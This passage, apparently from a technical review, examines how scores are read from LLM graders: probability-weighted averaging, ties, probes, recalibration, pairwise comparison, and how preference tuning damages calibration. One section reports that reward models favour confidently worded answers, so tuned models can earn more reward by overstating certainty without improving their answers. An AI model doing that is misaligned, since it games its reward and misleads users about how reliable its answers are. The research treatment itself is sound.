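At temperature 0, both answers get an 8. If each possible score is weighted by its probability, the weaker answer averages 7 × 0.3 + 8 × 0.6 + 9 × 0.1 = 7.8 and the stronger one averages 8.2. This puts the answers in the right order without changing the model or its probabilities.

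The stronger answer can still rank higher even if tuning concentrates the probabilities. If each probability is raised to the fourth power and the results are rescaled to sum to 1, the weaker answer has about 5.9% on a 7, 94.0% on an 8 and 0.1% on a 9, and the stronger answer has the same percentages in reverse order. The averages are then about 7.94 and 8.06, so the stronger answer is still ahead, but the gap has shrunk from 0.4 to about 0.12. At the tenth power, the gap is about 0.002, so small that a trivial change to the prompt could outweigh it.

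Concentration can also reverse the order of two answers' average scores, not just compress the difference between them. Suppose one answer has a 40% chance of a 9, a 30% chance of a 7 and a 30% chance of a 6, while another is certain to get an 8. The averages are 7.5 and 8. After raising the probabilities to the fourth power and rescaling them to sum to 1, the first answer's average is 8.03, which puts it ahead.

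A user who can't see the probabilities can estimate the average by sampling several scores, but this works poorly when the probability is concentrated on one score. In the fourth-power example, if the user samples ten scores for each answer, there is about a 29% chance that all twenty will be 8, leaving the two answers tied.

Sato and colleagues used this kind of read-out in the before-and-after comparison described in the previous section, averaging ten sampled scores per item. The tuned models' scores still bunched, so taking the single most likely score can't fully explain the bunching, although ten samples give only a rough estimate of the average.

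### Reading the probabilities

An exact average requires the probability of every possible score at the point where the model writes its score. Anyone who runs an open model can read these probabilities, but many commercial services hide them or show them only for the most likely tokens. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) set its requirements for a grader in advance. The model had to provide the probabilities for its first output token, write each possible score as a single token, and be able to answer without a reasoning stage. Several commercial models failed because their interfaces did not provide these probabilities.

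The single-token requirement matters because some models write 85 as an 8 followed by a 5. Suppose a grader gives 25% to 85, 20% to 90 and 20% to 92. The most likely score is 85, but the most likely first digit is 9, so a model that picks the most likely token at each step will write a score in the nineties. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026), a study of how models rate general statements about kinds of things, gives this as one reason why a written rating can differ from the most probable one. In that study, written ratings and probability-weighted averages correlated at 0.77 to 0.99, depending on the model and the question.

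When a model is asked for a rating, its most likely output sometimes isn't a number. *Is Your Neighborhood Safe?* (2026) asked models to rate the safety of urban neighbourhoods from 1 to 10, and some responses began with a refusal. A program can still rescale the probabilities of the ten numbers to sum to 1 and average them. But if those numbers together had only 2% of the probability, the average would ignore the other 98%. The study therefore recorded the total probability on numbers alongside each rating.

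Services that reveal only the 20 most likely tokens cause a smaller problem, since an unlikely score may be missing. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026), which tested graders that handle images as well as text, gave each missing score a probability of 0.00001. If the grader writes an explanation first, the program must also distinguish the final score from other numbers in the text, such as "Step 2". The study's search rules found the right position in all 300 outputs checked by hand.

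### Averages compared with most likely scores

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) report in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* that the average of a judge's score distribution did better than its most likely score in every evaluation setting they tried. This is good evidence that the less likely scores usually contain information about quality.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) found a similar but less consistent advantage for averaging with a much larger grader, Qwen3-235B. On RewardBench 2, which tests whether a grader picks good answers over bad ones, averaging raised the overall score from 0.698 to 0.744. The gain was larger on questions with several equally good answers, from 0.729 to 0.833. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares chatbots, averaging raised agreement with people from 60.4% to 62.7% but lowered the rank correlation with human annotations from 0.70 to 0.67.

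In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) combined averaging with a finer scale. The grader scores each answer out of 100, and the method averages the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, then converts the result to the original five-point scale. They tested the method on answers to 580 questions from two chatbot tests, with reference scores that people had checked.

The goal was for a grader's scores to agree with its own pairwise choices. A conflict was any case where the grader scored one answer higher but did not prefer it in a direct comparison, or gave two answers the same score but preferred one of them. With Llama 3.1 70B Instruct as the grader, combining averaging with a 100-point scale reduced conflicts from 23.32% of pairs to 14.89%. Averaging alone, on the five-point scale, reduced them to 17.08%, and the 100-point scale alone reduced them to 17.94%. G-Eval,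 an earlier averaging method that doesn't rescale the probabilities to sum to 1, reached 15.77%.

Part of this improvement would occur even if the new scores contained no extra information. Suppose a grader gives both items in a pair the same score, but picks a winner when it compares them directly, and does this for 20 pairs. All 20 count as conflicts. Adding a tiny random number to every score would break the ties and remove about half of the conflicts by chance.

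The gains were smaller when the scores were compared with reference scores, which is a better test. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama, TrustJudge's score was closer to the reference than the original method's in 51.8% of cases on a five-point scale and 54.5% on a 100-point scale. For the 3-billion-parameter version, the figures were 45.4% and 54.7%. Averaging therefore made the graders more self-consistent, but it moved their scores only slightly closer to the reference, and not in every setting.

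How scores are read from a grader also affects models trained on its judgements. Wang, Song and colleagues used DPO to train two small models, once on preference pairs chosen by ordinary five-point scores and once on pairs chosen by averaged 100-point scores. They then measured how often GPT-4o preferred each model's answers to a standard set of answers, adjusting for length. Using the averaged scores raised this rate from 19.1% to 20.5% for a Llama model and from 16.8% to 18.5% for a Qwen model. Without the length adjustment, the gains were larger, at 3.2 and 3.7 percentage points, so some of the unadjusted gain may have come from longer answers.

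### Averaging after written reasoning

Users often ask a grader to explain its reasoning before it gives a score, hoping for a more careful judgement. This can make it less useful to average the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. Wang, Zhang and Choi found that written reasoning often lowered graders' performance, and their explanation is that it concentrates probability on one score. Little probability then remains on the neighbouring scores that could separate similar essays.

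Reasoning could still help when the grader has to check a calculation or find an error in a long argument. A user could also keep the reasoning, sample several explanations and average the resulting scores, which takes more computation but doesn't require access to probabilities.

Wang, Song and colleagues found much less consistent results with a grader trained to reason. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B's scores conflicted with its pairwise choices in 58.8% of pairs, compared with 29.7% for Llama 3.1 8B. TrustJudge's averaging lowered the figures to 49.3% and 23.8%. They suggest that training on mathematics may have reduced the model's ability to judge. But the two models differ in their whole training history, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of written reasoning.

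### Ties and internal signals

Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, measured how often graders give two answers the same score. They took 5,000 prompts from a public preference dataset, each with a chosen and a rejected answer, and asked 12 tuned models to score each answer separately. The preferences came from GPT-4. Strict agreement counted only the pairs in which the chosen answer scored higher, while lenient agreement also counted ties.

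On a scale from 1 to 5, strict agreement was 50.1% for Llama 3.3 70B and 16.9% for InternLM2.5 20B. Lenient agreement, which also counts ties, was 92.6% and 85.9%. Llama therefore gave tied scores to 42.5% of pairs and got 7.4% wrong, while InternLM tied 69.0% and got 14.1% wrong.

| | Right | Tied | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, scale of 1 to 5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, scale of 1 to 10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |
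| InternLM2.5 20B, scale of 1 to 5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% |
| InternLM2.5 20B, scale of 1 to 10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% |

Both graders tied often, but only Llama seems to have made real distinctions that the five-point scale hid. When Llama separated two answers on that scale, it was right 87% of the time. The ten-point scale reduced its ties by 15.4 percentage points, and 11.1 of those points became correct decisions. InternLM was right only 55% of the time when it separated answers on the five-point scale. The ten-point scale halved its ties, but the additional decisions split almost evenly between right and wrong, so its scores became more varied without its judgement improving.

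Girrbach and colleagues then tried three ways to get a finer score from inside the model, which they call latent judges. One is the probability-weighted average. Another asks the grader whether the answer is good and uses the probability of "yes" as the score. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) explains that a written "yes" or "no" reduces this probability to two values and so creates many ties. These two methods need token probabilities but no training.

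Girrbach and colleagues' remaining method is a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations just before the model writes a score. Probes work only with open models, whose activations are accessible, and they have to be trained on example pairs. The team trained one set of probes on existing preference pairs and another on answers from strong and weak models, treating the strong models' answers as better.

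They tested all the methods on ten collections of answer pairs. The table shows average accuracy for five graders, with the probes trained on existing preference pairs. Selene-1 and Prometheus 2 are models fine-tuned specifically for grading.

| Grader | Written score, 1 to 10 | Average by probability | Probability of "yes" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 14B | 74% | 80% | 76% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76% | 80% | 75% | not tested |
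| Selene-1 70B | 78% | 82% | 74% | not tested |
| Qwen3 14B | 74% | 64% | 78% | 78% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 66% | 0% | 7% | 73% |

Averaging improved three of the five graders by four to six points. Girrbach and colleagues broke ties between written scores at random, so a tied pair earned half a point on average, which made the comparison fair. Using the probability of "yes" was less reliable and reduced Selene-1's accuracy by four points.

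Averaging failed badly for the other two. Prometheus 2 didn't follow the new prompts, so its probabilities at the expected position were useless as scores. Girrbach and colleagues attribute Qwen3's result to poor calibration. The score of 10 may also explain it, because if a model writes 10 as a 1 followed by a 0, a program that reads only the next token will count a top mark as a bottom one.

The benefit was clearest when graders ranked many answers to the same prompt. Girrbach and colleagues collected answers from 22 models to each of 1,000 prompts and compared the graders' rankings with GPT-5 mini's. Averaging raised Llama's rank correlation from 0.30 to 0.45 and Phi-4's from 0.38 to 0.42. It lowered Qwen3's from 0.40 to −0.15, which is a reason to check a new read-out on known examples before relying on it.

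Averaging barely improved predictions of ratings on a five-point scale. Across several rating datasets, the average correlation stayed at 0.59 for Phi-4, fell from 0.61 to 0.60 for Llama and rose from 0.63 to 0.64 for Selene-1. These datasets include many obviously good and bad answers, which a coarse score can already separate. The extra detail from averaging matters more for choosing between answers of similar quality.

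The probes support this view most directly, since they derive a score from the grader's activations, which may hold information that its own output doesn't reflect. For Prometheus 2, the probe was seven points more accurate than the written score. However, a probe learns from labelled pairs, so it may find features that predict the labels but that the grader never used to judge quality. For example, probes trained on strong and weak models' answers could learn to recognise those models' styles. A successful probe shows that the information is somewhere in the network, but it doesn't establish that the grader made the finer judgement and failed to express it.

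None of these experiments compared a tuned grader with its base model using the same read-out. They show that a tuned grader's written score often leaves out useful information, but they can't show whether tuning had already removed some.

### Temperature and recalibration

Sato and colleagues tried remedies that change the scores after tuning has concentrated them. They used two datasets on which the tuned models' scores were concentrated, English-German translations and English grammar corrections, and still averaged ten samples per item.

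Raising the sampling temperature flattens the probabilities. In the fourth-power example, a temperature of 4 would exactly restore the original probabilities and the gap of 0.4. But in practice a user doesn't know how much tuning concentrated the probabilities, or whether it did so evenly, and a high temperature also makes absurd scores more likely. Sato and colleagues tried temperatures of 0.4, 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3. Higher temperatures reduced bunching, especially in the models with the most of it, but didn't reliably improve agreement with people. For translations, each model's default temperature worked best, which was 1.0 for Gemma and 0.7 for the other three.

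Recalibration gives less weight to scores that a grader uses too often. For each sampled score y, the weight is

w(y) = q(y) / p(y),

where q(y) is how common the score is among human ratings and p(y) is how common it is in the grader's output. The final score is the weighted average of the ten samples. The method needs enough human ratings to estimate q, but it works without access to the model's probabilities.

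An invented example shows two weaknesses of recalibration. Suppose 8 makes up 80% of a grader's scores and 20% of human scores, so its weight is 0.25, while 5 makes up 2% of the grader's scores and 15% of human scores, so its weight is 7.5. If all ten samples for an item are 8, the recalibrated score is still 8, so the method can't separate items that the grader scores 8 every time. If one of the ten samples is a 5, the ordinary average is 7.7 but the recalibrated score is 5.7, so a single stray sample can lower the score by more than two points.

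Sato and colleagues' results were mixed. Recalibration reduced kurtosis, their measure of bunching, in six of eight tests, but the correlation with human scores rose in four and fell in the other four. The largest rise was from 0.25 to 0.30, for Mistral on grammar, and the largest fall was from 0.18 to 0.02, for Llama on the same task, even though Llama's scores had become less bunched. Spreading out the scores evidently doesn't guarantee that the grader recovers the right distinctions.

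### Changing the score range

Sato and colleagues consider changing the score range the most promising of their remedies. They compared scales of 1 to 5, 0 to 9 and 1 to 100. On the English-German translations, moving from the 0–9 scale to the 1–100 scale raised Gemma's correlation with human scores from 0.08 to 0.14. Gemma's base model had reached 0.33, so the change recovered about a quarter of the loss. The other three models' correlations changed by no more than 0.02.

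For grammar, a narrower scale tended to work better. Scores from 1 to 5 gave the highest correlation for Gemma and Llama and tied with 1–100 for Mistral, while Qwen did best with 0–9. Moving Qwen to 1–100 lowered its correlation from 0.37 to 0.30. Sato and colleagues also cite Stureborg and colleagues, who earlier found that a wider range reduced accuracy. A user who wants the best range therefore has to test several on human-scored examples. Changing the range needs no special access, only an edit to the prompt.

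A wide scale doesn't ensure fine-grained scores either. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) asked GPT-5 to score chatbot answers from 0 to 100 at temperature 0. The model used only about 20 different values and gave both answers the same score in about two-thirds of the pairs that shared a prompt.

Changing the scale can also change the judgement itself. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) kept the answers the same and changed small details of the grading prompt. Replacing the scores 1 to 5 with letter grades changed 18% to 20% of GPT-4o's scores, depending on the dataset. Listing the score descriptions from highest to lowest changed 20% to 24%. Adding a reference answer worth 5 points changed about 46% in the two datasets where they tried it.

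Li, Dou and colleagues used a temperature of 0, so random sampling didn't cause these changes. Most were probably small, since letter grades moved GPT-4o's scores by only about 0.2 points on average. Some may have come from reporting only the most likely score. If a grader gives 51% to a 4 and 49% to a 3, moving two percentage points from the 4 to the 3 changes the most likely score by a full point but the average by only 0.02. They didn't test whether averaging made the scores more stable.

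### Regression on human scores

A grader's written explanation can contain distinctions that its score lacks. Two essays may both get an 8, even though the explanation for one mentions several unsupported claims and the explanation for the other mentions only a spelling mistake. In *Quantitative LLM Judges*, Sahoo, Karnuthala and colleagues (2025) use both the explanation and the score to predict the score a person would give. The original grader, which they call the "base judge", is an off-the-shelf tuned model, not a base model in the sense used here.

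In their simplest method, a second network turns the explanation e into an embedding φ(e), and a linear regression predicts the human score:

predicted score = θ · φ(e) + w · b + c,

where b is the grader's score, and the regression learns θ, w and c from human-scored examples. If θ is 0, w is 1 and c is 0, the result is the grader's original score. If only θ is 0, the regression can correct leniency or stretch a narrow range, but two essays with the same score remain tied. To separate them, it has to use the explanations.

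This version needs only the grader's text, an embedding model and a set of human scores, not the grader's probabilities. Sahoo and colleagues also describe three other versions. The first predicts the probability of each possible human score, and also uses the grader's token probabilities. The other two predict which of two answers a person would prefer. One starts from the grader's own comparison of the pair and also uses its token probabilities, while the other combines the grader's separate evaluations of each answer.

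They tested the methods on four datasets with two original graders, and report that the regressions consistently improved on both graders and were about ten times faster to train than a fine-tuned grader. A later account of the work, *Quantitative LLM Judges Using Post Hoc Score Calibration* by Rossi, Bhattacharya and Kveton, claims consistent improvement only on the metrics that the regressions optimise. For example, a regression that minimises squared error might bring scores closer to people's without improving their order.

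The main limitation is that the method needs human scores. The training sets in the two experiments on individual scores had about 8,600 and 20,300 ratings, more than many users could collect. Sahoo and colleagues argue that regression should need fewer ratings than fine-tuning because it learns far fewer parameters. The regression can still fail when new texts differ from those it was trained on. If it was trained on summaries, it may learn which complaints matter in a summary, but other complaints may matter in an essay. It may also learn that people rate certain topics harshly, which would improve its predictions without revealing anything about the grader's judgement.

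*Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a related statistical correction. It assumes each answer has a hidden human preference score and estimates how measurable features make the grader depart from it. The framework covers both individual scores and pairwise comparisons.

### Pairwise comparison

Comparing two answers directly can break ties that arise when a model scores them separately. Landesberg tested this with GPT-5 on 7,000 pairs of answers. When GPT-5 scored the answers separately, 59.8% of the pairs tied. When it compared them directly, with the option of declaring a tie, only 3.9% of the pairs tied.

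In 3,662 pairs, the separate scores tied although the reference scores favoured one answer. When GPT-5 compared the two answers directly, it picked a winner in 97.9% of these pairs. Its accuracy was 78.5%, compared with about 50% for guessing, and ranged from 66.3% for pairs that were close in quality to 94.1% for pairs that were far apart.

This is strong evidence that equal scores don't mean the model judges the answers equal, but weaker evidence that the finer judgement was present when GPT-5 scored each answer alone. Seeing two answers side by side gives the model new information, such as a fact that one includes and the other omits. Landesberg's pointwise test used only the written scores, so it can't show how many ties a probability-weighted average would have broken.

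Comparison also helped GPT-5 choose the better answer in each pair. In Landesberg's tests, GPT-5 achieved 21.1% of the possible improvement over a random choice when it scored the answers separately and 61.2% when it compared them. Including 500 easy pairs, each with one deliberately unhelpful answer, raised the overall results. Comparison did not always help in stricter tests that required a choice among four answers with a limited number of calls.

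Pairwise grading needs no access to probabilities, but it takes many more calls than separate scoring. Each pair must be graded in both orders because the grader may favour whichever answer comes first, and this doubles the number of calls. Users commonly record a tie if the winner changes with the order, which brings back some of the ties they wanted to avoid.

The resulting choices can also contradict each other. Wang, Song and colleagues looked for sets of five answers in which a grader preferred A to B and B to C but did not prefer A to C, or rated A equal to B and B equal to C but not A equal to C. They found such contradictions in 15.2% of sets for Llama 3.1 70B and 54.7% for Llama 3.2 3B, and most involved ties. Some of these may reflect limited precision rather than confusion. If three answers deserve 7.0, 7.3 and 7.6, and a grader can't detect differences smaller than 0.5, it will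 rate each neighbouring pair equal but prefer the third answer to the first.

TrustJudge reduces these contradictions by adding up the grader's probability for each result (win, loss or tie) across both orders, then choosing the result with the largest total. This lowered the rates to 4.4% and 17.8%. It also raised agreement with the reference comparisons from 80.4% to 81.6% for the larger model and from 72.1% to 78.9% for the smaller one. However, the method requires access to token probabilities.

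Comparison can magnify other biases too. Sahoo and colleagues cite earlier findings that superficial features sway pairwise graders more easily than pointwise graders, and they report that their own results favour combining two separate evaluations. A pairwise choice also gives no absolute standard. A teacher deciding whether an essay should pass learns little from knowing that it is better than another, since both may deserve to fail.

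## Whether a tuned grader's probabilities can be trusted

Averaging over score probabilities relies on the small probabilities a grader gives to its less likely scores. These measure the grader's uncertainty well only if they match how often its judgements prove right. Several studies have found that tuning weakens this match, but they disagree about which training step causes this and whether the model has lost the information or just stopped expressing it.

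### Expected calibration error

A model is well calibrated if 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a model's answers into bins by confidence, often ten of them, and take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. They then average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

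ECE = Σ (n / N) · |accuracy − confidence|,

where n is the number of answers in a bin and N is the total.

Suppose a pairwise grader makes 100 comparisons. In 60 of them it is 95% confident and picks the better answer 48 times, or 80% of the time. In the other 40 it is 60% confident and right 24 times, or 60% of the time. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.15 and 0. Weighting each gap by its share of the comparisons gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

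A grader can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) and still judge badly. One that picks at random between two answers and always reports 50% confidence has an ECE of zero. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) trained a model only to reduce its ECE. The ECE fell almost to zero, but the model drifted towards random guessing and got 25% of four-option questions right.

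### Calibration before and after tuning

The best-known result comes from OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023), which plots accuracy against confidence on part of MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. The base model's plot lies close to the diagonal that marks perfect calibration, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.007. After tuning, the ECE rises to 0.074. The report compares only the base model with the finished one, so it can't show which stage of tuning made calibration worse.

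*Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting* (He, Cui and colleagues, 2023) compared open Llama models of 7 to 70 billion parameters with their tuned versions on seven tasks. Every tuned model had a higher average expected calibration error (ECE) than its base model.

The base models needed worked examples to do well. Without them they were underconfident, because they gave much of their probability to text other than an answer letter. He and colleagues therefore split the probability of a letter into two parts:

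P(letter) = P(letter, given that the model answers with a letter) × P(the model answers with a letter).

If a base model has a 20% chance of starting its answer with an option letter, and 75% of that probability goes to B, the raw probability of B is only 15%. Worked examples raise the 20% and leave the 75% roughly unchanged. They did little to improve the tuned models' calibration, because those models already answered with a letter and were overconfident about which one.

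He et al. then followed two 7-billion-parameter models through tuning. They tested the models on MMLU questions without worked examples. Llama's confidence rose during SFT and again during RLHF. Mistral's stayed the same during SFT and rose sharply during DPO, which turned it into Zephyr. Mistral after SFT was the only tuned model that kept its base model's calibration.

They also trained Llama 7B on the trivial task of picking the option that contained a given word. Training only the answer format kept calibration on MMLU close to that of the base model with worked examples. Training the choice of letter made the model overconfident on MMLU, although the task had taught it nothing about the exam subjects. This happened with both SFT and DPO, and was worst with DPO on pairs that differed only in the chosen letter.

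Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, reached a different conclusion about the training stages. They tuned the same 7-billion-parameter Llama on either Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers generated by a GPT model, or OpenAssistant, a set of conversations written by volunteers. SFT on either dataset generally worsened calibration, more so with Alpaca and with longer training. Applying RLHF to the Alpaca-tuned model did not significantly worsen calibration further.

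| | He and colleagues, Llama | He and colleagues, Mistral | Zhu and colleagues, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference method | RLHF | DPO | RLHF, training few weights |
| Test | MMLU, no examples | MMLU, no examples | MMLU with five examples, Wikipedia facts, ordinary text |
| After SFT | Confidence rose | Confidence unchanged | ECE generally rose |
| After preference tuning | Confidence rose further | Confidence rose sharply | No significant change in ECE |

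The two Llama results may not conflict, because the row entries describe different quantities. If confidence rises from 60% to 65% while accuracy rises from 45% to 50%, the model becomes more confident but its calibration error stays at 15 points. In a test without examples, where the base model starts out underconfident, higher confidence can even improve calibration.

Zhu and colleagues' training method is another likely reason. For RLHF they used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. Their SFT experiments showed that LoRA limits the harm to calibration, with further passes through the data often raising ECE by only about 0.001. Their RLHF stage could therefore do less harm to calibration than full training could. It also started from a model that SFT had already made overconfident, and its reward model was trained on rankings from GPT-4 rather than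 from people.

The studies suggest that neither SFT nor DPO is the sole cause of poor calibration. SFT was enough to harm calibration in Zhu and colleagues' experiments, and the Mistral results are good evidence that DPO can harm it when SFT has not. Zhu and colleagues suggest that Alpaca did more harm than OpenAssistant because its answers were less varied. If so, the training data affect calibration much as they affect the diversity of outputs.

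### Reward models that favour confident wording

These studies used token probabilities, but a user can also ask a model to state its confidence. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether reward models encourage high stated confidence. They took answers from RewardBench and added a random confidence score, either between 0 and 3 or between 7 and 10. When two copies of an answer differed only in this score, the reward models consistently favoured the copy with the higher score, whether the answer was good or bad.

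A language model trained against such a reward model can raise its reward by stating higher confidence, without improving its answers. Leng and colleagues' comparison of models before and after preference tuning is consistent with this. On a set of common-sense questions, the SFT models stated a range of confidence levels, while the RLHF and DPO versions mostly stated high ones.

Leng and colleagues also say that RLHF worsens calibration, but their results are mixed. For Llama 3 8B, expected calibration error fell in 9 of 12 comparisons, which covered six datasets with and without written reasoning. For Mistral 7B without reasoning, it rose slightly on five of the six datasets.

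A model's expected calibration error (ECE) can fall even as its confidence rises. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Llama's accuracy with reasoning rose from 54.8% to 73.9% after RLHF, and its ECE fell from 0.437 to 0.257. If the model was overconfident in every bin, its average stated confidence equals accuracy plus ECE, which gives 98.5% before RLHF and 99.6% after. The model was nearly always certain both times, and its calibration improved only because it was right more often.

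One of Leng and colleagues' remedies rewards the model during training for stating high confidence when an answer scores above the recent average, and low confidence when it scores below. On the common-sense questions, this improved the average level of confidence, reducing Llama's ECE from 0.173 with ordinary RLHF to 0.046. But the chance that a random right answer had higher stated confidence than a random wrong one stayed at 58%, where 50% is guessing, so stated confidence still gave users little help in telling which answers to doubt.

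### Preference collapse as an explanation

Xiao, Hou and colleagues link poor calibration to preference collapse, the tendency of preference tuning to amplify a majority's choice. They argue that training a model to put nearly all its probability on the preferred answer in each pair leads it to put nearly all its probability on one letter in multiple-choice exam questions, whether or not that letter is right.

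They repair the model with further SFT on 3,000 multiple-choice questions with known answers. They compared this with temperature scaling, which leaves the model unchanged and flattens its probabilities using a single number, T, chosen on held-out questions. With T at 2.5, a value that He and colleagues take from earlier work, a 95% preference between two options becomes 76%. The table gives ECE on questions like those used for the repair and on ARC-Challenge, a separate set of science questions.

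| | Similar questions: tuned model | Temperature | Fine-tuning | ARC-Challenge: tuned model | Temperature | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.069 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.085 | 0.022 | 0.033 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.133 | 0.116 | 0.023 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.132 | 0.099 | 0.042 |

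Fine-tuning did best on similar questions. On ARC-Challenge, temperature scaling was about as good as fine-tuning for Tülu and better for Vicuna. Temperature scaling also did best for all four models on similar questions when the measure covered the probability of every option, not only the chosen one. That measure is more relevant when a user averages over all possible scores.

Training on correct answers does repair calibration, but this is weak evidence that preference tuning caused the damage, since such training could improve calibration whatever had spoiled it. Xiao, Hou and colleagues list Vicuna as an RLHF model, but its developers describe only supervised fine-tuning on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared, so its overconfidence can't come directly from a preference objective. The researchers also deliberately chose poorly calibrated models, and left out Meta's own Llama 3.1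 8B partly because its calibration was decent. This sample therefore doesn't support their claim that the problem is universal.

He and colleagues chose the temperature T that brought the tuned model's probabilities closest to the base model's on five example questions. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, this was the only method they tried that improved calibration on every task. Much of the change from tuning on these tasks was therefore a sharpening of the probabilities, which adjusting T could partly reverse. But the best T differed widely between tasks, so a value fitted on exam questions may be wrong for essays.

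### Saying an answer and believing it

In forum discussions of the GPT-4 result, some people interpreted the calibration plots differently. They suggested that a tuned model's probability of saying "yes" may differ from the probability it assigns to "yes" being true, so the plots may not show any loss of knowledge.

For a base model the two are close. Its probability for "yes" is an estimate of how often "yes" comes next in text like the prompt, and after an exam question that is roughly how often "yes" is the right answer. Tuning for reward changes what the number means. Suppose the model's information supports "yes" with 70% probability, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If the model says "yes" with probability q, its expected reward is

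0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q,

which is highest when q is 1. A quiz contestant who is 70% sure of an answer does the same and gives that answer every time.

The KL penalty softens this only a little. The expected rewards of the two answers differ by 0.4, so with β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the starting odds by exp(4), or about 55. Odds of 70 to 30 become about 127 to 1, and the model outputs "yes" 99% of the time. A calibration plot would show severe overconfidence, even if the network still contained the information behind the original 70%.

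If this is right, a tuned model should sometimes be able to report a distribution that its own answers don't follow. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) found this in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*. They told GPT-4o to choose A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and it chose A in all 200 calls. When they asked it for the distribution instead, it gave 70% and 30%, but this was an easy test because the prompt contained those numbers.

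Jang and colleagues' test on real opinions is stronger. They took 100 questions with five-point answers from surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. In one method, GPT-4o answered each question as 100 different people, each described by race, sex, age, education, income and party. In the other, GPT-4o estimated the percentage of the public choosing each option in a single call. They measured error by total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to make two distributions match. The error was 0.46 for the simulated people and 0.22 for the direct estimate.

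The simulated people varied too little. In a separate test with 50 repeated calls, 57% of the combinations of person and question produced the same answer every time. Simulating people who matched the actual survey respondents didn't help, and the error was 0.48. The model's description of the public's views was more accurate even on the 25 questions it described worst, with an error of 0.34, compared with 0.49 for the simulated people.

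Jang and colleagues gave OLMo-2 models five target distributions to follow, and the average error rose with each stage of tuning, from 0.24 for the base model to 0.32 after SFT, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. They also tested a version of Mistral with SFT but no RLHF, and its average error was 0.45, compared with 0.20 for its base model. A Qwen model with extensive further training on code, but no instruction tuning, did slightly better than its base model.

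These results make the forum argument more plausible, because a model's answers can be far more concentrated than the information it can report. But describing public opinion is a different task from judging one's own chance of being wrong. Leng and colleagues' reward models gave higher scores to answers stated with confidence, so tuning can reward a model for overstating its certainty in its own answers. It doesn't similarly reward overstating how many Americans support a policy. A grader might therefore give a more useful reply to "what share of readers would prefer B?" than to "how sure are you that B is better?", though none of these studies compared the two questions.

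### Asking a grader ten times

A common way to estimate a grader's uncertainty is to repeat the same request and count how often it gives each answer. If a grader's information supports answer B with 70% probability but it outputs B 99% of the time, there is a 90% chance that ten calls will all return B. A user would take ten matching answers as near-certainty. More calls would not help, because they would only estimate the 99% more precisely.

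*Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested repeated votes from two tuned models used as pairwise graders. It compared them with ten judgements for each of 1,000 pairs of answers, and measured expected calibration error (ECE) for several ways of reading the grader's confidence.

| | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of 10 votes | 0.140 | 0.217 |
| Share of 30 votes | 0.137 | 0.208 |
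| Token probability of A or B | 0.129 | 0.210 |
| Stated confidence | 0.118 | 0.185 |
| Stated confidence after reasoning | 0.087 | 0.169 |
| Token probability with temperature scaling | 0.083 | 0.153 |

Both graders were better calibrated when asked once for a confidence figure after written reasoning than when their confidence was measured by counting 30 votes. Each vote followed its own sampled reasoning, but the votes still varied too little to reflect how often the graders were wrong. Tripling the number of votes hardly changed the calibration error, which suggests a consistent bias rather than sampling noise.

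Changing the prompt between calls may bring out more variation in a model's answers. When Jang and colleagues shuffled the answer options, rephrased the question and moved the description of the person, the survey error fell from 0.46 to 0.36 with the same number of calls. Changing only spaces and punctuation had almost no effect. They did not test graders, and a grader's score may change after rewording more because of sensitivity to the prompt than because of uncertainty about the work.

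### Extreme probabilities in pairwise judgements

When a user combines several graders' probabilities, an extreme one can decide the result. If one grader gives answer A a 99% chance of being better and another gives it 40%, the average is about 70%, which favors A. The first grader's 99% may reflect heavier tuning rather than better evidence. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026), which also works with panels of graders, describes language models as often overconfident in this role.

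*Who can we trust?* (2026) proposes estimating how strongly each grader's probabilities respond to real differences in quality. It fits these estimates together with the ranking of the items, based on the consistency of each grader's comparisons. Temperature scaling can also correct each grader separately, but it needs human labels to set the temperature.

The same probabilities can become training labels. A hard label records only that A beat B, while a soft label records, say, a 70% preference for A. For a soft label p, the reward model's loss is

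−p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d),

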